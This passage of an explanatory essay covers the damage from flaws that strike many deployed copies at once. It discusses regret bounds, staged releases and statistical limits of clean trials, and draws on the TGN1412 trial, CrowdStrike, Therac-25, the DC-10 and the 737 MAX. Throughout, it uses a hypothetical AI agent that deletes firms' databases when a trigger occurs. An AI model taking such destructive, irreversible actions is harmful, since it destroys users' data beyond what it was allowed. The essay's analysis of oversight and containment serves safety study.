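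Christiano's *ρk* is a worst case, whereas (*H*/*T*)*τ* in the database model is an average. If each of the hundred agents could delete one database within the response time, *ρk* is a hundred databases, even in a year when only five firms would have lost theirs. A developer can therefore judge whether a setting is low-stakes without predicting whether the triggers will coincide. However, the test can be too strict for reckless agents, which do not deliberately choose the same worst moment to act.

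### How far the bound can be trusted

The bound overstates how much delay adds to regret in the long run. Ryabchenko and colleagues cite a 2002 argument that gives a smaller bound when the delay is fixed. In this argument, *k* separate learners take turns. Each makes *T*/*k* decisions and always has its feedback before its next turn, so it learns as if there were no delay, with a regret of about *ρ*√(*T*/*k*). Their total regret is *k* times that, or about *ρ*√(*kT*). In the example with a million decisions, this is 10,000 instead of 100,000.

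The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) shows that a single learner can reach the same rate, and no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. So a delay a hundred times as long makes regret only about ten times as large in the long run. A few very late reports also add little regret if the rest arrive promptly, because the bound Ryabchenko and colleagues prove for varying delays depends on the total delay.

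None of this helps during the first *k* decisions, because the learner has no feedback yet. *T* is at most *k* in this period, and setting *T* = *k* in the smaller bound gives *ρk* again. The losses at the hundred firms that lose their data in one afternoon all happen in this period.

The standard proof of these bounds also needs *convex* losses. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so a learner that keeps moving downhill reaches the lowest point. The loss of a neural network, as a function of its weights, has many low points, and training can end at a poor one. *Online Non-Convex Learning* (2019) obtains the same √*T* growth without convexity, but only for a learner that has an "oracle", a procedure that solves the hard problem of finding the best fit to past data.

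*Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control* (Chen, Minasyan and colleagues, 2021) proves a bound for neural networks themselves. It applies to extremely wide networks that stay close to their starting weights, where the loss is nearly convex. The required width grows with at least the 36th power of the number of arbitrary examples the network must be able to fit, so the theorem does not cover the models that companies deploy. Christiano accepts that there is no proof for ordinary networks but expects them to behave similarly, since anything that makes training difficult should hold back aligned and misaligned models alike. This conjecture about training is plausible, but the claim that *ρk* limits the damage before retraining does not depend on it, because that claim follows from the definitions of *ρ* and *k*.

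The bound also depends on the developers being able to tell good decisions from bad ones. Buhl and colleagues allow for an error rate *ε*′ that remains even after training has worked as well as it can. The bound then becomes *O*(*ρk*√*T* + *ρε*′*T*), and its second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, *T*, however quickly the developers retrain. With *ρ* at 1, *k* at 100 and *ε*′ at 1%, the two terms are equal at 100 million decisions. Beyond that, the remaining errors add more to the bound than the delay does. In the database model, the corresponding case is *d* = 0, a flaw whose harms nobody recognises.

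### Learning before the first harm

A low average loss is not enough when a single mistake can be irreparable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most regret guarantees assume a learner can recover from any mistake, because it learns by trying everything. Regret can grow more slowly than the number of decisions, yet the total can still include many disasters. The paper uses "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error, so deleting a database with no backup would count.

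Plaut and colleagues therefore replace the usual sum of losses with the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe on each decision. The agent tries to maximise this product, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe every time. An agent that is 99.9% safe on each decision has only about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand decisions without a catastrophe. Since the agent cannot safely learn by trial and error, it can ask a mentor, such as a human supervisor, what to do.

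Plaut and colleagues first show that, in general, an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help at a steady rate forever or, in the worst case, be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They then give a method that works if two conditions hold. The mentor's advice about one situation must be nearly as safe in similar situations, and the mentor's way of deciding must be simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting where catastrophes can't happen. With this method, the agent becomes almost as safe as the mentor over time, while the share of decisions on which it has to ask falls towards zero.

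For the database agent, this would mean asking an engineer before deleting anything that does not closely resemble a database the engineer has already cleared. The agent would learn before the first harm, so the method could protect all hundred firms even if they encountered the trigger on the same afternoon. But the agent has to recognize that a case is unfamiliar, and an agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy might not ask.

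## What has happened when one flaw struck many at once, and would staggering have helped?

In March 2006 a new drug put all six people who received it into intensive care. In July 2024 a faulty file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. In both cases the operator controlled when each person or machine was exposed and could have staggered the exposures. The official reports are detailed enough to estimate how much harm that would have prevented.

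### The TGN1412 drug trial

TGN1412 was an antibody made to stimulate T cells, which help to direct the body's immune response. On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in its first human trial, at a private research unit on the site of Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six received the drug and two a placebo. The flaw was that infusing the drug triggered a violent immune reaction in people, though it had not done so in the animals that researchers had tested.

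Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), who later treated the men, report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* that the infusions began at 8 a.m. and followed one another at ten-minute intervals. The sixth man to get the drug received it at 9 a.m., according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007). Each man's first symptom, a severe headache or lower back pain, came between 50 and 95 minutes after his own infusion. By the time the first man felt ill, staff had given the drug to nearly all the others.

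The men's blood pressure fell after about four hours. Twelve hours after his infusion, one man was struggling to breathe and doctors put him on a ventilator. Four hours later all six were in intensive care, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All survived, though two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

The doses were spread over an hour, though later accounts often describe the six as dosed simultaneously. The harms were still simultaneous in the sense used here, because they all arrived before anyone could respond.

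The trial included waiting periods, but only between groups. Researchers planned to treat four groups of eight, each at a higher dose than the last, and to observe each group for 14 days before starting the next. This wait protected the 18 later volunteers who were due to get the drug, because the British medicines regulator suspended the trial the day after the first group fell ill, before the second group started. There was no comparable wait within the first group, so five more men received the drug before the first man's reaction could reveal its danger.

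### How many volunteers would a longer gap have spared?

The answer depends on which symptom would have made staff stop. Headaches are common in drug trials, even among people on placebo, so staff might have carried on after the first one. A sharp fall in blood pressure is harder to dismiss, but it came 210 to 280 minutes after the infusion. The table is based on the timings Suntharalingam and colleagues recorded, and on the assumption that staff stop as soon as the symptom appears.

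| Gap between doses of the drug | Men dosed if staff stop at the first symptom | Men dosed if staff stop at the first fall in blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 minutes (actual) | 5 or 6 | 6 |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 4 | 6 |
| 2 hours | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| 5 hours | 1 | 1 |

A two-hour gap would therefore have spared five of the six men if staff had acted on a headache, and three or four if they had waited for the blood pressure to fall. A five-hour gap would have spared five either way. Blood tests would not have helped with gaps this short, because staff sent the samples to an outside laboratory and did not have the results while the men were getting worse.

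The trial's planners had some reason to expect a delay of this length. The Royal Statistical Society points out that in monkeys, two immune signalling proteins had peaked about two hours after the first dose. An immunologist had also told the ethics committee that such a reaction was possible, though unlikely. Neither the committee nor the regulator's medical assessor questioned the short intervals.

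The Society concluded that it was "clearly not necessary" to treat six people at once to assess safety. It found no compelling reason to do so apart from speed, cost, convenience and less variable measurements. It recommended a "proper interval", long enough for problems to emerge before the next person gets the drug. If staff treated volunteers in pairs, one on the drug and one on placebo, six pairs would need five intervals. With one-day intervals, dosing the group would take less than a week, which is shorter than the 14-day wait already in the plan.

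A government inquiry under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, reached the same view. According to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*, the inquiry advised that in trials of this type only one person should get the first dose, with enough time for a reaction to develop before anyone else is dosed. Pharmaceutical Technology quotes the inquiry's recommendation that staff give doses one after another "with an appropriate period of observation between dosing".

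### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated Falcon, its software that watches computers for signs of an attack. New versions of the software went out in stages, first to the company's staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Small files describing new threats went out without staging, because they were meant to keep up with attackers.

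The flaw was in a software version that CrowdStrike released in February 2024. One part of the software expected 21 pieces of information about each event, but another part supplied only 20. This did no harm while the threat files accepted any value for the 21st item, because the program never had to read it. On 19 July a new file required a particular value for that item. As CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains, the program tried to read the missing item, went past the end of the list in memory, and crashed Windows.

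CrowdStrike sent out the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft estimated that it affected about 8.5 million machines, or less than 1% of all Windows machines (TechTarget, *CrowdStrike*). That averages about 109,000 machines a minute. The failure disrupted services at hospitals, airlines and other organisations.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that already had it, because each had saved a copy to its disk. Falcon also loads very early during startup, so that malicious software cannot get in first. An affected machine therefore crashed again each time it restarted, before it could download the corrected file. An anonymous engineering account, *Post-mortem · Deploy / operator error*, describes technicians starting machines one by one in a restricted mode and deleting the file by hand. Many machines had encrypted disks, each of which needed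 its own recovery key. The number of connected machines did not return to about 99% of its usual level until 29 July.

The withdrawal did protect every machine that had not yet connected. Time zones had accidentally staggered the exposure. The file went out in the early afternoon in Sydney but just after midnight in New York, so office computers in the Americas that were off for the night never received it.

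Deliberate staggering would have prevented nearly all of the harm. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the machines that crashed, and had still taken 78 minutes to react, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The crash followed soon after the file arrived, so a handful of machines would have revealed it, and a single test computer might have been enough. CrowdStrike had checked the file with a separate validation program, which was written on the wrong assumption that all 21 items would be there, and had not run the file in the part of Falcon that would read it.

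CrowdStrike dealt with the trigger first, by changing the validation program to reject any file requiring a particular 21st value. Repairing the flaw itself took longer. The company added the missing item and a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list, and planned to release the repaired software for all affected versions by 9 August, three weeks after the crash. It also began sending new threat files to a small group of machines first, and gave customers more control over when and where to install them.

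### What people learned about other flaws

Neither failure left time for same-flaw learning, but both led to a good deal of cross-flaw learning. CrowdStrike checked the rest of its software for the same mismatch, wrote new tests for every field a threat file can use, and hired two outside firms to review its code. Its staged release of threat files should limit the damage from any kind of fault in them.

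After the drug trial, investigators reproduced the reaction in a laboratory. Science|Business' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial* reports that TGN1412 provoked it in human cells only when tested in conditions resembling organs in the body, with the drug fixed to a surface. This helped explain why earlier tests had missed the danger, and suggested a way to check similar drugs for it before giving them to anyone. The British regulator also began taking expert advice before approving the first human trials of higher-risk drugs, according to *Guidelines for phase 1 clinical trials* (2012) from the ABPI, the British pharmaceutical industry's trade association.

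The European Medicines Agency, which regulates drugs in the European Union, published a guideline on first human trials in 2007. A volunteer still died in a 2016 trial of a different drug in Rennes, France, after which the agency revised the guideline, according to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*.

### Staged release and waiting periods

In a staged release, engineers release the new version to a small group of machines first, called the *canary*, and then to larger groups, called *rings*. After each step they wait and collect data, and if something goes wrong they return to the old version, which is called a *rollback*. AI companies also use staged releases and rollbacks.

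The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* describes a similar procedure for drug trials. One person gets the drug first, sometimes alongside one person on placebo. Staff then wait and review all the data before treating anyone else. How long they wait depends on how the drug behaves in the body and how uncertain they still are about it. The trial's written plan must include rules for stopping, and in trials on healthy volunteers, one serious reaction to the drug is enough to stop. With such a rule, staff do not have to decide during the trial whether a symptom is bad enough to halt it.

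A waiting period protects the next group only if it lasts longer than the harm takes to appear and be noticed. In the agency's example, a trial moves to a higher dose after reviewing 48 hours of data, but a serious reaction appears on the seventh day, by which time the next group may already have had the drug.

Rare triggers cause a similar problem. Suppose the developer of the database agent releases it to five firms, waits two weeks, and then releases it to the other ninety-five. Suppose also that each firm will meet the trigger once in the year, at a random time. The chance that any of the five meets it during those two weeks is only about 18%, so the flaw would usually go unnoticed until after the wider release. For a 95% chance of seeing the flaw first, the developer would have to wait about five and a half months with five firms, or about seven weeks with twenty. CrowdStrike's file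 was much easier to catch because it crashed machines almost at once.

Some flaws appear only with age. To find them early, operators can fly a few aircraft much more often than the rest, so that these show wear first. Their lead has to be larger than the differences in how long individual aircraft last. The three Comets that failed had lasted between about 900 and 3,000 flights, so an aircraft flown 500 flights ahead of the others could easily have been sound when one with fewer flights broke up.

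The leading aircraft must also fly in the same conditions as the rest. One based in a dry climate might never have shown the corrosion that salt water caused in Aloha Airlines' Boeing 737.

### How few pauses are enough?

Every pause delays the benefits of a new drug or a software update, so it matters how many pauses are needed. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015) studied this question mathematically in *Batched Bandit Problems*, with clinical trials in mind. In their model, doctors have two treatments and do not know which is better. They treat patients in batches and see the results of one batch before starting the next. The two treatments could also be the old and new versions of an AI agent.

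In Perchet and colleagues' method, half the patients in each batch get one treatment and half get the other until the results clearly show that one is better. Everyone after that gets the better treatment. If the results are still unclear before the last batch, everyone in that batch gets whichever treatment has done better so far.

Regret here is the average benefit lost because some patients got the worse treatment. Suppose there are *T* patients in *M* batches. In the worst case, regret grows roughly in proportion to

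*T*^(1/(2 − 2^(1−*M*))).

With one batch the exponent is 1, so regret grows in proportion to the number of patients. As the number of batches rises, the exponent quickly approaches 1/2, the best doctors could achieve if they saw each result before treating the next patient. The table applies these exponents to a million patients. It leaves out constants and slowly growing logarithmic terms, so only the rough proportions matter.

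| Number of batches | Approximate size of worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250 |
| One per patient | 1,000 |

A single pause gives about 99% of the possible improvement. Perchet and colleagues also prove that no other method with the same number of batches can do much better.

The result depends on making the first batch small. If doctors divide a million patients into five equal batches, they treat 200,000 before they learn anything, and 100,000 of those get the worse treatment. With two batches, the first should contain only about 10,000 patients. This supports the usual practice in software of starting with a very small group and then widening quickly.

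In a simulation with 10,000 to 40,000 patients and normally distributed results, five well-chosen batches did better than the fifty or so used by a standard method. The standard method did better in most of the other simulations, but it would often be impractical. In an example from Perchet and colleagues, where each batch's results take six months, their method would take a year and a half, while the standard one could take 28 years.

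*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extends the result to more than two options. It also shows that choosing the size of each batch based on earlier results helps very little, so an operator can plan the stages in advance without losing much.

These results rest on assumptions that reckless agents may not meet. The doctors know roughly how many patients there will be, and they see all the outcomes from one batch before starting the next. Outcomes vary within limits, so no single patient's can outweigh thousands of others. Most importantly, each outcome is independent of the others, and the odds never change. An agent that works well on every day but one does not meet this last assumption, and its first four batches could all look excellent.

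### What a clean trial does not rule out

Even when failures are independent, a stage with no failures is weaker evidence than it seems. If an agent has a probability *p* of failing in any hour, its chance of getting through *n* hours without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so if *p* were higher than 3/*n*, a clean record of that length would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and this result is known as the *rule of three*.

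Suppose a fleet runs for a million agent-hours a day, which is about 42,000 agents working around the clock. The developer first releases a new version to 1% of them for one day and sees no failures in those 10,000 hours. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3 per 10,000 hours. At that rate, the whole fleet would have 300 failures a day.

The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, warns that the rule can make a side effect nobody has seen look more common than it is. But one clean day cannot rule out 300 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 3 million clean hours, which would take the whole fleet three days to accumulate and 1% of it 300 days.

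Adding a middle stage helps. If the developer goes from 1% of the fleet to 10%, the upper bound for the first day at 10% is 30 failures. If that day is also clean, the bound for the whole fleet falls to about 27 a day. Widening tenfold at each step therefore exposes customers to about 30 possible failures a day at each step, instead of 300.

A clean result in a small group is very weak evidence of safety. If all six men had taken TGN1412 without a reaction, the 95% upper bound on the risk of a severe one would still have been 39%. (This is the exact figure, since the 3/*n* formula is accurate only for samples above about 30.) Giving the drug to one person first is good at catching a reaction that affects almost everyone, as this one did, but it would usually miss a reaction that affects one person in ten.

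The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed any failure. When a trial reports no harms, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the developer recognises only one failure in ten, the bound after 10,000 hours with no recognised failures is 3,000 failures a day.

Hours of use may not be independent either. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* combines three trials in which fluoride varnish caused no reported harm. Many of the children had the varnish several times, and a child who tolerates it once will probably tolerate it again, so the researchers calculated the bound under several assumptions about how correlated each child's reactions were. An agent's hours are likely to be correlated too if it does similar work for the same firm every day. If the 10,000 hours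 came from 100 agents running for 100 hours each, a correlation of 0.01 between one agent's hours would double the bound, to about 600 failures a day.

### Triggers that reach every copy on the same day

A common trigger makes the problem much worse. If a flaw causes harm only on certain days, and on those days affects every agent, then running ten thousand agents for a day tests only one day. The *n* in the rule of three is then the number of days, not agent-hours. After two weeks without harm, the upper bound on the trigger's rate is 3/14 a day, or about three every two weeks. An operator would need three years without harm to be 95% confident that the trigger comes less than once a year on average, however many agents it ran.

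The flaw in Falcon caused no failures in the 142 days between the February software release and the arrival of the July file. CrowdStrike released the February software under its usual staged procedure, and the mismatch between 20 and 21 items passed every stage because no threat file yet required the 21st. Four threat files that used the new feature also worked as expected. Waiting longer at each stage in February would not have revealed the flaw, because its trigger did not exist yet. Only Windows machines still running software from before the February version were safe from the July file.

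CrowdStrike controlled when the July file went out, so it could have released the file in stages even though it had missed the flaw. Nobody can stagger triggers such as a date or a market crash. If the database agent misreads 29 February, it could pass a staged release lasting from March until the following January, and then fail at all one hundred firms on the same day.

Testers can look for some of these flaws by setting a computer's clock forward, much as flying a few aircraft more hours than the rest of the fleet can reveal wear early. They can also replay past events, such as a network failure, to see how the agent responds. But they can only test for triggers they have thought of. For the rest, firms have to rely on protections such as backups that the agent cannot delete.

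## Why do operators sometimes fail to learn when failures are spread out?

If the hundred firms with the database agent encounter the trigger over a year instead of in one afternoon, most of them avoid harm only if the developer uses the time to fix the flaw. Operators do not always do this. In each of the three cases below, operators had warning of a flaw from one failure weeks or months before the next, but did not prevent it. The table counts days from the first harm.

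| Case | Next harm | Cause identified | Regulator halts use or orders a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 radiation machine, from June 1985 | 53 | 312 | 617 |
| DC-10 cargo door, from June 1972 | 629 | 24 | 632 |
| Boeing 737 MAX, from October 2018 | 132 | 9 | 135 |

For both aircraft, the regulator took this last step three days after the second accident, although it had known the cause since shortly after the first.

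### Therac-25: six overdoses and no common cause

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with beams of electrons or X-rays. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no official body ever investigated, so Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

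AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical locks that could stop a dangerous beam. AECL left some of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The Therac-20's software had related errors, but they injured nobody because the hardware stopped the beam. When AECL analysed the safety of the Therac-25 in 1983, it excluded software errors. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion and gave no reason for the figure.

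The first patient, in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver a beam without spreading it out, and AECL's engineers said it could not. Seven weeks later, a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an overdose. AECL accepted that something had gone wrong but blamed a small switch. It changed the switch on its machines and told clinics that the machines were now safer.

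The third overdose was in Yakima, Washington, in December. AECL told the clinic that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents. It gave the same answer in March 1986 to a hospital in Tyler, Texas, and suggested that the hospital might have an electrical fault. The hospital found none and put the machine back into use on 7 April. Nobody traced the problem to the software until after the machine gave another patient an overdose four days later.

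Each clinic knew only about its own patients. Only AECL, the manufacturer, heard from all the clinics, and it told Yakima and Tyler that nobody else had a problem. Patients and staff noticed injuries and asked about them, but nobody compared the reports, so for the first four overdoses the chance that AECL would recognise a harm as a sign of the flaw (*d* in the earlier formula) was close to zero. In aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes has to notify the other countries involved, so the manufacturer is not the only one to receive reports.

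The wrong explanation for Hamilton did further damage, because it led to a repair that reassured everyone and left the flaw in place.

Finding the software error did not end the overdoses either. The US Food and Drug Administration declared the machine defective in May 1986 and asked AECL for a plan to correct it. Clinics kept treating patients while AECL revised the plan, and in January 1987 a different software error caused an overdose in a second patient in Yakima. The more basic flaw was that the machine had no independent hardware to protect patients from software errors. A Canadian regulator had asked AECL for more hardware safeguards in November 1985, before four of the six overdoses. In February 1987 the American and Canadian authorities had AECL tell clinics to stop using the machine for routine treatment, and AECL finished its plan that July.

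### The DC-10 cargo door: a known cause and a voluntary repair

On 12 June 1972, the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 tore off at 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario. As air rushed out of the hold, the cabin floor above collapsed and damaged the cables that ran through it to the tail. The pilots still landed in Detroit. Eleven of the 67 people on board had minor injuries.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) soon knew what had happened. According to its *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA near Windsor* (1973), the latches had not closed fully, and a ground worker had forced the handle shut with his knee. A force of about 120 pounds could bend the mechanism enough to let the handle close, and the bent mechanism could also switch off the cockpit's warning light.

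An earlier warning had come in 1970, when a cargo door blew off during tests, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*. Three airlines had since reported trouble with the motors that closed the latches. Thirteen days before the accident, the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, had recommended making the motors' wiring thicker. American Airlines had not yet done this and was not required to.

On 6 July the NTSB recommended a door handle that could not close unless the locking pins were in place. It also recommended vents between the cabin and the hold, so that the floor would be less likely to collapse if a door came open for any reason. The FAA replied the next day that airlines were checking the doors every 100 flying hours and would make the manufacturer's recommended changes within 300 hours.

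The FAA did not issue an airworthiness directive, which would have made the changes mandatory. Its regional office had begun to prepare one, according to Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009), but the head of the FAA settled the matter personally with the president of McDonnell Douglas's Douglas division. Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery* reports that company executives talked the FAA out of a directive, and that the company's own recommendations were less fundamental than the NTSB's. *DC-10 Case*, an encyclopedia article, suggests that the FAA held back because it then had a duty to promote the aviation industry as well as keep it safe, and a public order would have helped Lockheed, which made a competing airliner.

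On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its rear cargo door soon after leaving Paris, and all 346 people on board died. The manufacturer's records wrongly showed that workers had made one of the recommended changes to this aircraft before delivery. The FAA issued a binding directive on 6 March, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974). By December 1975 the FAA had amended another order on the doors, *Airworthiness Directives; McDonnell Douglas DC-10 Series Airplanes* (1975), four times.

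The investigation worked well here. It produced recommendations that addressed the flaw within 24 days of the accident, and another 605 days passed before the crash near Paris. Most airlines may well have followed the manufacturer's advice in that time, but a voluntary repair leaves the flaw in any aircraft whose owner is slow or whose records are wrong. Something similar happened in 1989, when a Boeing 747 lost a cargo door over the Pacific. The FAA's *Boeing 747-122* records that the NTSB listed a lack of timely action by Boeing and the FAA after an earlier door incident as a contributing factor.

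### The Boeing 737 MAX: waiting for the software

The 737 MAX entered service in May 2017 with new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. It relied on only one sensor, so a fault in that sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

This happened on Lion Air Flight 610 from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. The pilots counteracted MCAS more than twenty times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes the following months in detail.

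Boeing and the FAA identified the danger quickly. On 7 November, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency order warning that a faulty sensor could make the aircraft repeatedly push its own nose down. The FAA told pilots to use an existing procedure for a "runaway stabilizer", in which part of the tail moves without a command. The main step is to switch off the motor that moves that part.

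The order did not mention MCAS, which was also missing from the pilots' manuals. The FAA had removed the name from an earlier draft because it thought an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency. Most pilots first heard of MCAS three days after the order, from a message Boeing sent to airlines. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, later told the committee that the order was clearly insufficient. She wrote that a faulty sensor sets off warnings quite unlike those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer, and that the order required no training.

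The FAA had already decided that the permanent fix was to redesign MCAS. On 27 November a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that this would take "maybe six weeks-ish". So the people in charge understood the flaw reasonably well and were working on a repair. Until it was ready, safety depended on how well pilots coped with a faulty sensor.

### One crew in a hundred

On 3 December the FAA estimated the risk using its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), assuming that one crew in a hundred would fail to respond correctly if MCAS went wrong. It estimated that leaving MCAS unrepaired, with the order to pilots in force, would lead to 15.4 more fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, according to The Columbian. The FAA expected the fleet to reach 4,800 aircraft and fly for thirty to forty years, which works out at roughly one crash every two to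 three years.

The FAA must issue at least an airworthiness directive when such an analysis predicts more than 0.02 crashes. The MAX figure was 770 times that, but the order to pilots was already a directive, so the threshold required no further action. A review board considered the analysis on 11 December. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on the software, which the FAA expected by July 2019.

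The evidence for the one-in-a-hundred assumption was weak. Under FAA guidance, pilots should recognise and react to a runaway stabilizer within four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing mentioned this test in at least six internal documents, but the House committee found no evidence that it had told the FAA or its customers. One slow pilot does not establish a failure rate, but the test showed that an expert could fail, and the Lion Air crash had just shown that an airline crew who had never heard of MCAS could fail too.

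Estimates of this kind often come from judgement. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian that for a different analysis he once asked several FAA pilots how often a crew would mishandle a certain failure. Their answers varied wildly, and he settled on one in a hundred, roughly in the middle.

After the MAX crashes, Congress ordered an outside review of the FAA's risk assessment method. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found no apparent way for the method to properly assess how reliable crews are in the situations they actually face. The method's handbook gave no guidance on uncertainty, so an analyst could report an estimate of 15.4 crashes without a range. The FAA had only one recognised expert in the method. The review recommended collecting data on how crews perform, accounting for uncertainty in the inputs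 and results, and studying whether outsiders should check important analyses.

The National Academies committee could not comment on the MAX analysis itself because the FAA declined to discuss it with them. The House committee thought the analysis's assumption grossly overestimated how many pilots would respond correctly.

### What the second crash says about the estimate

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The two MAX crashes together killed 346 people. Ethiopian investigators found that the crew had switched off the motor that moves the tail, as the FAA's order instructed. The crew could not move the tail by hand, so they switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

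The second crash came 132 days after the first. The expected number of crashes in that time is 0.18 at a rate of one every two years, or 0.12 at one every three years. If crashes happen at random, the chance of at least one in that time is between 11% and 17%, so a second crash that soon was unlikely but not extraordinary.

However, this calculation uses the average rate over the fleet's whole life, and the fleet was still very small. About 240 MAXs were in service when the Lion Air aircraft crashed, and 387 by March. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for thirty years, 15.4 crashes is about one per 9,400 aircraft-years. The MAXs were in service for only about 113 aircraft-years between the two crashes, so the expected number of crashes was 0.012, or about one chance in eighty. The FAA may have assumed fewer total years of service, which would raise this figure somewhat, but its estimate still seems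 to imply that a crash so early was very unlikely.

One crash is too little data to estimate a rate precisely. A 95% confidence interval based on one event runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 expected crashes. The range of 0.12 to 0.18 is well inside that interval, while the figure adjusted for fleet size is below it. The crash is therefore some evidence that the FAA's estimate was too low, but we can infer very little from it about the size of the error.

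The crash is more informative for comparing specific assumptions. Suppose that ten crews in a hundred would have failed instead of one, with the rest of the analysis unchanged. The expected number of crashes rises from 0.012 to 0.12, and the chance of at least one rises from about 1.2% to 11%, so the crash is about nine times as likely under the pessimistic assumption. Someone who had thought the two assumptions equally plausible should now put about 90% on the pessimistic one. Someone who had thought it ten times less plausible should now be almost undecided.

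Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the crashes, defended the decision to let the MAX keep flying. According to Aerospace America (2019), he considered the order to pilots immediate and aggressive action. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its analysis agreed with the FAA's, and that the review board had considered the order sufficient until the new software was ready.

This defence would be reasonable if there had been good evidence that 99 crews in 100 would cope. But that assumption was untested, and the crews' response was the aircraft's only protection, so the decision would have been just as weak if the second crash had never happened. A simulator trial with ordinary airline crews could have tested the assumption within weeks. Boeing had planned simulator sessions for 13 March to evaluate the training that would accompany the new software, but the second crash happened before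 then.

### What has to happen between two failures

The three cases suggest that an interval prevents the next harm only if four things happen within it.

1. *Recognition.* Somebody accepts that the machine caused the harm.
2. *Attribution.* Somebody connects it with other harms from the same flaw, and finds the right flaw.
3. *Authority to stop.* Somebody who can halt the whole fleet knows about the danger and is willing to act before all the evidence is in.
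4. *A verified fix.* The repair reaches every copy, and somebody checks that it works.

The FAA had the authority to ground the MAX, but the information may not have reached the right person. Ali Bahrami, its head of aviation safety, told the House committee that he was not familiar with the details of the December analysis. In February he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off".

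The FAA also wanted a lot of proof before it would ground the MAX. The day after the second crash, it announced that it had no data to act on. By 12 March, China, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the plane, but the FAA still saw no basis for doing so. It changed its mind on 13 March, after Boeing showed that the two flights had followed similar paths and that a part from the wreckage was in the position in which MCAS operates. The other regulators had less evidence, but they thought the crashes were similar enough to justify grounding the plane while they learned more. BOAC had also grounded its Comets after the first loss, before anyone knew the cause.

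The power to stop matters more when repairs are slow, and operators often underestimate how long repairs will take. Boeing expected the MCAS repair to take about six weeks, but it took two years. During the grounding, engineers found further problems with the flight computers and wiring, and the FAA did not let the MAX carry passengers again until November 2020, 751 days after the Lion Air crash. At a rate of one crash every two to three years, flying throughout that period with the order to pilots as the only safeguard would have led to 0.7 to 1 further crash on average. The FAA could have ended the danger at once by grounding the fleet in November 2018.

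### How much a lost interval is worth

When harms arrive together, the operator loses only the learning that would have taken place between them, which can be much less than the learning that was possible. If the deletions are spread over a year and the developer of the database agent responds in two weeks, it saves about 95 of the hundred firms. If it instead takes 312 days, as long as it took to trace the Therac-25 overdoses to software, about 86 firms lose their data. Only 14 more would lose it if all the deletions came in one afternoon.

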